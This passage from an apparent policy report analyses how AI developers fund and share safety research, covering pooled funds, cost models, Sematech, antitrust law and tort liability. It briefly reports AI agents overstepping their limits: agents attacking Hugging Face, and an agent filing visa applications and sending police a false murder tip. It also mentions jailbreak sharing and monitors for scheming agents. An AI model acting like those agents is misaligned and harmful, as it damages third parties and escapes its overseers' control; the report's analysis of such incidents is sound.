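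Bounties often require secrecy. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements. The companies have good reason to require this, because publishing a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. But a flaw in one model may also exist in others. Durner, who entered an OpenAI contest to find flaws in its openly released model, describes another entrant's finding that also held for a different OpenAI model. If testers can report a flaw only to the company that pays them, rivals with the same flaw may remain exposed.

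A purchase commitment can make a product widely available without spreading the knowledge of how to make it. Pfizer and GSK supplied vaccines to poor countries without having to teach other manufacturers how to make them. MSF criticises this arrangement for doing nothing to help new producers compete. If the method behind an AI monitoring tool were kept secret, outside researchers would also be unable to inspect it for weaknesses or build on it.

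## Can rival developers fund safety research together?

Rival developers could pay into a pooled fund, from which one body would finance research that all of them can use. If four developers each contribute $3 million, each gets the use of $12 million of research for a quarter of the price. The pool also spreads the risk of failure. If a single $3 million project has a 20 per cent chance of producing something useful, a pool that funds four independent projects has a 59 per cent chance of at least one success.

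Contributors can still free-ride. Suppose the next dollar of pooled research would save each of the four developers 40 cents. Together they would save $1.60, but the developer that contributes the dollar would get back only 40 cents.

### Matching money and conditional pledges

An outside funder can change this calculation by matching contributions. If a government adds $2 for each dollar that a developer gives, that dollar funds $3 of research and saves the developer $1.20, so the developer gains by contributing. In this example, any match above $1.50 is enough. A fixed government grant would not have this effect, because it does not grow with the developer's contribution. The match also has to be money that the government would not otherwise have spent on safety research, or the developer's dollar brings in no extra funding.

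Developers can create a similar incentive for one another. Suppose each promises to pay a dollar only if the other three do. A developer that signs pays $1 toward $4 of research, which saves it $1.60. If it refuses, nobody pays and it saves nothing. In the earlier example of the $12 million project under full liability, a conditional pledge would prevent any developer from leaving the other three to pay.

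This works only if the other developers would really cancel the project. Three of them would still gain $6 million each by going ahead without the fourth, so the fourth may refuse and expect them to pay anyway. They could make the threat to cancel more believable by giving the money to an independent body that had to return it if anyone dropped out. But then a single developer could block the project. If only three developers had to join, the project could survive one refusal, though each developer would rather be the one that stayed out.

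A pledge doesn't help if the project costs more than the developers would save between them, as in the same example without liability. A pledge also covers only the contribution, so a developer can pay $3 million into the pool and cut $3 million from its own safety team.

### When does joint research mean more research?

Working together can also change how much research companies want to do. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to sell. Research that cuts a firm's own cost per unit by *x* also cuts its rival's by β*x*. The spillover β runs from 0, when the rival learns nothing, to 1, when it learns everything. Firm 1's cost per unit is therefore

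*c*₁ = *A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂,

where *A* is the cost without any research. Each further saving is harder to find, so research costs a firm γ*x*²/2. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total that the two firms sell. If each firm then chooses its sales to maximise its own profit, firm 1 sells

*q*₁ = [*a* − *A* + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*.

The last term, with *x*₂ in it, is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. Firm 1 learns from that research, but it also faces a competitor with lower costs. The benefit is larger than the harm when β is above ½, so firm 1 sells more, and the reverse is true when β is below ½. A firm that chooses its research alone ignores this effect on its rival, while two firms that choose their research together, but still compete for customers, take it into account. Cooperation therefore raises research when β is above ½ and lowers it when β is below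 ½.

The table shows how large the difference can be when *b*γ is 2. Spending is relative to a baseline of 100, which is what firms spend when they decide separately and the spillover is 0.2.

| Spillover (β) | Research spending if firms decide separately | Research spending if firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 141 |
| 1 | 29 | 231 |

When firms set their research budgets separately, they spend less as spillovers grow, because each firm gains less of an advantage from its own work. If the two firms started with a spillover of 0.2 and then had to publish everything, their spending would fall from 100 to 29. If they also set their budgets together, it would instead rise to 231. A pool that shares its results could therefore increase research, even where forcing each firm to publish would reduce it.

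Research on rare catastrophes seems to fit the favourable case, because it is unlikely to win many customers from a rival. If research doesn't affect sales, cooperation increases it whenever there is any spillover. The unfavourable case is a method for improving reliability that customers notice and a developer can keep secret. Rivals that set a joint budget for such work might agree to do less of it, which is one reason competition law restricts agreements between them. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders.

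### What happened at Sematech

The best-known evidence on joint research comes from American chipmakers. In 1987, 14 leading semiconductor companies, worried about their shrinking market share, formed a research consortium called Sematech, which the government supported with $100 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimates how membership affected research spending, profits, investment and productivity, using the accounts of all American semiconductor companies.

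The working paper *High Tech R&D Subsidies* considers two hypotheses about how joining a research consortium affects companies' spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, membership obliges companies to spend more on research that benefits other firms. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating one another's work, so they can spend less. The paper points out that only the commitment hypothesis gives the government a reason to pay. If a consortium merely saves its members money, they have reason enough to pay for it themselves.

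Sematech's members cut their own research spending relative to their sales. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment of the consortium, reports that Irwin and Klenow took this as evidence that Sematech mainly reduced duplication. It describes the cut as small and only marginally statistically significant in data from 1971 to 1993.

A fall in spending can also mean that companies are making less effort. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine. If they run the test once and split the bill, their total spending halves and they learn just as much. If they were testing different machines and test only one after joining forces, their spending also halves, but they learn half as much. Company accounts look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to know which projects each company dropped and whether the consortium replaced them. The ratio of research spending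 to sales can also fall simply because sales rise.

In 1992 the US General Accounting Office concluded that the Sematech consortium had shown joint research could improve an industry's technological position. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* contrasts this with Irwin and Klenow's more critical view. Both views could be partly right, since an industry can improve its technology while the public pays for research that companies would have done anyway.

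The consortium also preferred practical work, with about 80 per cent of its research money going to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Much of its early work helped suppliers of chipmaking equipment, which benefited members without giving any one of them an advantage. An AI pool run the same way might produce good shared testing tools but little of the exploratory research that developers are most likely to neglect.

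Duplicating work is also less wasteful in safety research than in testing a machine. If three laboratories use different methods to study whether a model is deceiving them, they can catch one another's mistakes. A pool that paid for only one of the three studies would save money, but its members might trust a wrong answer.

### The AI Safety Fund

AI developers have tried pooling money on a much smaller scale. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors. The donors included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund totalled a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

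The AI Safety Fund announced its first grants in April 2024. They paid for new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models, including benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund and approached the first grantees itself. It promised to publish the research results on the fund's website, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Researchers could study only models that developers had already deployed, although a warning might be most useful before a model is released.

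Late in 2024 the AI Safety Fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It received more than 100 and chose 11, which shared over $5 million. The grantees named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) include Apollo Research, for monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users, and SecureBio, for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

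By then the fund had a new manager. The Meridian Institute said in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the developers, took over. The Forum now decides who gets money to look for faults in its members' models. It says the 11 projects came through a rigorous review. Several of them could embarrass its members, so there is no sign that it avoided awkward topics. But researchers who hope for another grant may be more careful about what they propose. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security.

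### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched a larger pool, the Alignment Project, in 2025. In February 2026 the project awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined its backers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the more than £27 million total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

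Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, although they can use whatever the researchers publish. They may be free-riding, or they may prefer to do their own safety research or support other researchers.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also received computing power and advice from the institute's staff. The subjects included cryptography, game theory, cognitive science and the mathematics of computation. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies should do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but that they have no particular advantage in many other kinds. It also says outsiders should explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. Pooled funding suits such work well because mathematical results are easy to share.

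OpenAI says its grant did not influence which projects the institute chose, and that it paid for more of the proposals experts had already reviewed. If the institute would otherwise have rejected those proposals for lack of money, this is good evidence that the grant funded additional research. The arrangement also gives OpenAI less power to steer researchers away from its own weaknesses. The companies still have some involvement, because the project's seven expert advisers include a Google DeepMind scientist, but they also include academics and the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

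The February announcement promised a second round that summer. A later notice in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who wants to hire a team for five years can't rely on a fund like this. Sematech received public money every year, while both AI pools have depended on occasional gifts. Neither pool's announcements mention a matching rule or a pledge that binds one company only if others join.

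It is too early to judge what either pool has contributed to shared knowledge. University researchers usually have their own reasons to publish. But the Alignment Project also offers private investment to turn alignment research into commercial products, and a company that takes this money may want to keep its methods secret.

### How small are these pools?

By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic spent $440 million on computing power for safety work in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would use up the AI Safety Fund's $10 million in about two days. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, would last about a week. OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million equals about four hours of its reported cloud spending in 2025.

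A single philanthropist can give as much as a whole pooled fund. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. OpenAI can find much larger sums when it wants to. In September 2026, less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it committed $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. That is more than 130 times its grant to the Alignment Project. But the programme offers AI tools, training and technical help, so much of the money will pay for known precautions, and the programme may win OpenAI customers.

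Developers can also pool money quickly for other purposes. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation promised $15 million in money and resources for mathematicians who check AI-written research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). This is more than the AI Safety Fund raised. Rivals can evidently pay into the same fund, at least when the sums are small and the subject gives none of them an advantage.

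The pools may be more useful than their small budgets suggest. A mathematician with a £450,000 grant, the average in the Alignment Project, may need very few chips. Sematech's members may have cut their own research in response to the shared funding, but AI developers are unlikely to have cut much because the pools are small. Cuts would become more likely if a pool grew large enough to replace part of a company's safety team.

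### Companies that give alone

A company can avoid bargaining with rivals by setting up its own fund. In August 2026, for example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each for safety work on models that anyone can download. The grants consist of credits for Tinker, the company's own product, so they probably cost the company less than their face value and may bring it new users.

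Anthropic and OpenAI have much larger funds, but neither company has promised a specific amount for safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups, and Anthropic's main example is helping workers displaced by AI. The Business Journal's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists the fund's purposes as supporting nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic effects.

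Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because the work has both commercial value and public benefit. This is reasonable for safety work that customers will pay for, but it doesn't settle who will fund research that has a large public benefit and no commercial value. A charitable fund could add most by paying for that research, and nothing in the announcement would prevent the new fund from doing so. Anthropic could also change the fund's priorities, since the fund is a company it wholly owns.

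The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds safety research as one part of a broad programme. At the end of 2025 its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion, which made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing.

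The foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks, but Fortune (2026) reports that it gave no time frame. Resilience covers four areas: defence against engineered diseases, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* says the model safety work will include independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* puts the first resilience grants at more than $130 million but doesn't say how much each area will get. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project. The foundation is spending more than $125 million on health data alone, about as much as on all the first resilience grants.

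Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify the health grants in *Public Data for Health* by arguing that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. The same argument applies to safety research. A foundation with $167 billion could pay for the $12 million project in the earlier example without matching funds, a pledge or any help from OpenAI's rivals, and it could require the researchers to publish.

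The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest, however, because nearly all of its assets are a stake in OpenAI. If research it funded led OpenAI to delay a profitable model, the foundation could lose far more than it spent on the research. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board. He may make the foundation more willing to fund research that carries this risk, but it could make a firmer commitment by setting aside a fixed sum for safety research and letting outsiders choose the projects.

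## What leads developers to share safety findings, and does competition law allow it?

A safety finding helps other developers only if they learn of it. Developers publish some findings, share others with rivals in confidence and keep the rest private. American competition law allows most of this sharing, but it is much less likely to allow agreements between rivals to slow AI development.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

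Publishing helps a developer hire. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the thinking that a frontier company can attract the best alignment researchers and gain credibility with policymakers by publishing its safety practices. A recent example is the recruits who, according to Amodei, chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices.

Sharing safety findings also builds a developer's reputation. When Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic tries to put "prudence over profit", he linked to its research and to a redacted risk report from August.

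Outside scrutiny can reveal problems that a developer missed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the independent evaluator METR investigated and published its findings in late August. Less than three weeks later, Dario Amodei, the CEO of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cited the investigation and urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

Finally, a developer that already takes a costly precaution gains if a common standard makes its rivals take it too. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used information they shared to draft common practices for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve either a harmless or a dangerous purpose.

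The most obvious reason for a developer to withhold a safety finding is its commercial value. Such cases are hard to document because companies have no reason to announce methods they keep secret. But the Forum protects its members' intellectual property even when they share information in confidence, which suggests that they have methods they don't want rivals to copy.

Developers also withhold findings because attackers could misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum has experts review its publications on AI and cyberattacks before release, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. In February 2026, the Forum said some of the tools it hopes to share are too sensitive to publish.

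Developers also worry about legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, basing their complaint almost entirely on executives' public statements. A published finding could likewise help an injured person prove that a developer knew about a danger.

Developers have more reason to publish some safety findings than others. A clever method for reading a model's internal activity attracts recruits. A report that a popular safeguard failed is more likely to attract criticism, although rivals that use the same safeguard may need that report more.

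### Papers, licences and confidential exchange

An openly published paper reaches the most people, including university researchers and small companies. But a rival may need the code, the test data or details of the training before it can use the method. Releasing a working tool saves the rival from having to build its own, and an open licence lets anyone use the tool for free under the licence's conditions.

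A developer could also charge rivals for a licence. In the earlier example of the $12 million project, each rival had to spend $3 million to build the finding into its model. Under full liability, the finding would save each rival $10 million, so each would pay up to $7 million for a licence. If the developer charged $5 million, it would collect $15 million from the three rivals, more than the project cost. Without liability, no rival would want a licence at any price.

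Knowledge is hard to sell, though. As Arrow pointed out, buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A patent avoids this problem by protecting an invention after its owner has disclosed it, but much safety knowledge, such as a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard, is not an invention.

Developers can exchange that kind of knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum. Its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025, described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, that covers three kinds of information:

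- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to break into or manipulate a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. Members also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling dual-use prompts on biology and cybersecurity.

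The Forum's account is useful evidence that rivals will share more than papers, but the Forum runs the exchange it is describing. It doesn't say how many warnings were shared or which companies supplied them, and it describes no flaw that a member fixed as a result. A member could therefore be taking a lot and contributing almost nothing. Tying access to contributions would discourage this, but members might respond by submitting trivial findings.

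The secrecy rules of bounties can leave rivals exposed to the same flaw. The exchange could solve this problem by letting a company that paid for a jailbreak pass it to the other members without publishing it. Only members would benefit, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to set up channels with governments as needed. Meserole (2026), in June testimony for the Forum, distinguishes the private exchange from the research and safety practices that the Forum posts on its website.

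Confidential exchange doesn't replace reporting to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues in a May briefing that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response have different purposes, and that a single system for all three could be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. An engineer fixing a jailbreak needs the exact prompt, while a regulator may care more about who was harmed and whether the company responded quickly.

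### What the law allows rivals to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

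The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research extra protection. Congress first passed it in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and standard-setting. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, it also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount.

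Two developers that want to test a safeguard together should usually be able to do so lawfully, because the Act covers experiments and testing. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models and both published the results. Developers would face legal trouble if they used their meetings to discuss prices or launch plans unrelated to the test. The Act also doesn't protect them if they unnecessarily restrict each other's separate research, so they couldn't safely promise not to look for a better safeguard on their own.

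Setting a common safety standard carries more risk because, although a standard can spread good practice, it can also shut out competitors. Courts generally apply the rule of reason here too. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members who voted against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. An AI standard could similarly shut out start-ups if it required a $50 million test that only large developers could afford.

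The research Act gives a standards organisation some protection if its procedures are open and balance different interests. But it doesn't protect the companies that take part, and a body controlled by three developers might not qualify.

An agreement on a release date is the legally riskiest of these arrangements. If two developers promise not to release their next models before 1 June, they directly limit what customers can buy, and a court might find the deal illegal without a full inquiry. Good intentions probably wouldn't be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defense based on the claim that competition itself is harmful.

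A developer may still delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did for six weeks. Developers could also adopt a standard under which nobody releases a model until it passes a safety test. This would delay some models but be easier to defend than a fixed release date, because a developer that passed the test sooner could release its model sooner.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several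 weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the collaboration to airlines helping one another on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Both companies could have been right, because the work that OpenAI described as safety coordination may not need a waiver, while a joint limit on the speed of development probably would need one. Amodei wrote only that "some forms of coordination" would be legally difficult.

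Four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making paid subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order on behalf of subscribers across the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

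The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. It cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The waiver argument looks weak, because a company that asks whether a plan is legal has not necessarily carried it out. The plaintiffs will presumably have to show that the companies agreed on something, and public statements by several executives that AI should slow down may not be enough. The plaintiffs accept that the companies are allowed to ask Congress for an exemption or for new rules.

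Even if the case fails in court, it could make developers more guarded. Executives now have a reason to say as little as possible about safety agreements they might otherwise have explained in public.

American officials have given the companies little reassurance. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request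 "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for safety conversations.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects the views of a politically mixed group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Several suggested that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the law should stay as it is but worried that legal uncertainty would discourage useful cooperation.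 A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

The experts' answers probably reflect a wider frustration with the lack of clear rules. In another poll by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, several experts asked regulators to restore "safe harbors", so that competitors would know in advance which collaborations are unlikely to lead to a case.

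### A standards body run by the developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating an industry standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They later went ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports.

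Such a body could turn one developer's finding into a practice that all of them follow, but it could also write the rules to suit its founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan on these grounds, saying that the rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", as Huamani and Chan report. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the three companies. Even so, outsiders would trust the body more if smaller developers and independent researchers could vote on its standards.

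### A cartel or a missed chance to cooperate?

The fear of a cartel has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's four largest carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls and of delaying their installation. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. They had a joint research programme and shared their patents on the devices without charge, so none could get ahead by inventing a better one. Sharing research can therefore reduce how much of it firms do, as the earlier model of two competing firms predicts when each sets its budget separately.

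The opposite fear is harder to document, because nobody outside the companies knows which safety talks their lawyers have stopped. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from working together even when it would clearly be beneficial. But the Forum's exchange has operated under existing law, and OpenAI went ahead with its talks without a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than one would assume from the argument over a waiver. On this evidence, the law has not stopped developers from sharing safety findings, though it may have made them slower and more cautious in doing so.

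Competition law is a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than to sharing safety findings. Suppose a three-month delay would cost 20 million subscribers $5 a month each in lost improvements, or $300 million. The delay would be worth the cost if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. A court following the 1978 engineering case would count the $300 million and probably ignore the disaster. But the risk estimate would come mainly from the developers, who might profit from the delay. It would be safer to let a government weigh the cost against the risk, and companies that obey a law requiring a delay don't need a private agreement. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership.

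A narrow exemption from competition law seems worth having for safety findings. With the kind of guidance the Chamber's experts prefer, developers would know what regulators think, but private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person who spoke to Claims Journal. An exemption limited to these subjects would protect the exchange of warnings without letting developers agree on prices or release dates.

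## Does legal liability make developers invest in safety?

Legal liability gives developers good reason to take the precautions that courts already expect. It gives them less reason to research new precautions, and research that makes a rival's models safer does almost nothing to reduce their own liability.

### What a developer pays under each rule

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that American developers already face negligence claims, because everyone has a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Strict liability is rarer and covers some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated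 area.

Suppose a developer's AI agents might break into other companies' computers and do $1 billion of damage. Without precautions, the chance of this is 5 per cent, so the expected damage is $50 million. A known monitoring system costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 2 per cent. For another $8 million, the developer could invent a second monitor that cuts it to 0.5 per cent. In this example, courts treat using the known system as reasonable care. The table gives the developer's total expected cost, including legal damages, in millions of dollars.

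| Precautions | Expected damage | Cost under negligence | Cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Known monitor | 20 | 10 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Known and new monitors | 5 | 18 | 18 + 5 = 23 |

Under a negligence rule, the developer buys only the known monitor. A new monitor would cost $8 million and prevent $15 million of expected damage, but the victims bear that damage, so the developer would save nothing by preventing it. Under strict liability, the developer bears the damage, so it invents the new monitor.

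Negligence law is better at spreading existing precautions than at encouraging the invention of new ones. In 1928, two American tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the coal barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeals court ruled in 1932 that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and held the tugs' owner liable. The injured party could point to a radio that anyone could buy, whereas it is much harder to convince a court that a company should have used a device nobody had invented.

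Inventing a precaution may even leave a company worse off. Once the second monitor exists and costs less than the damage it prevents, a court could consider it careless to omit the monitor, and the company would then have to use it in every later model.

Uncertainty about the law weakens this conclusion. If the developer thought a court was more than 40 per cent likely to find the known monitor inadequate, its expected cost with that monitor alone would exceed $18 million. It would gain by inventing the second one if having both would satisfy any court. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on companies that develop general-purpose frontier models, so a cautious developer might well do more than the courts turn out to require.

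Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability may also discourage developers from investigating or documenting risks, because the record could later help a plaintiff prove carelessness. They suggest that legislatures require the investigation, count it as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't need to prove carelessness, so a developer has less to fear from its own records.

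### Harm that escapes the courts

These calculations assume that every victim sues, wins and collects immediately. A victim whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

Developers don't always know when their AI agents have caused harm. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). Anthropic took months to find out that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). Those incidents did little damage, but if similar agents had quietly copied customer records, the customers might never have known whom to sue.

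If victims in the example could trace only a quarter of the damage, then under strict liability the second monitor would save the developer $3.75 million instead of $15 million. That is less than the monitor's $8 million cost. Delay reduces the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. If the developer pays eight years later and discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, the saving is worth only about $1.7 million today. But the threat of a long and expensive case can also make a company careful.

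Some harms are unlikely to lead to damages. A flood of false political stories, for example, may not injure anyone in a way that courts recognise. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. A company that cannot pay the full damages it might owe is called judgment-proof, and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. Shavell (1986) set out the economics in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. One result is that negligence can keep a company careful when strict liability no longer does. The example shows why, if we treat a company's assets as the most it can lose in court:

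| Company's assets | Choice under negligence | Choice under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | No precautions | No precautions |
| $250 million | Known monitor | No precautions |
| $400 million | Known monitor | Known monitor |
| $600 million | Known monitor | Both monitors |

A company with $250 million faces an expected loss of $12.5 million without precautions. Under a negligence rule, the $10 million monitor removes that loss. Under strict liability, the monitor only reduces the expected loss to $5 million, which brings the company's total expected cost to $15 million, so it does better without the monitor.

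The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but even Anthropic's $131 billion would cover only a fraction of the damage from an engineered pandemic. Liability also relies on developers' estimates of risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its dangers, and the threat of damages won't deter a company that wrongly thinks its model is safe.

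### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem. Since nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, courts would make developers pay for the risk when a similar failure does a small amount of harm. They would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

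Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that the developer could pay almost none of it. The expected harm is $100 million. The same weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs a bank $20 million. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay

$10 billion × 1/100 = $100 million,

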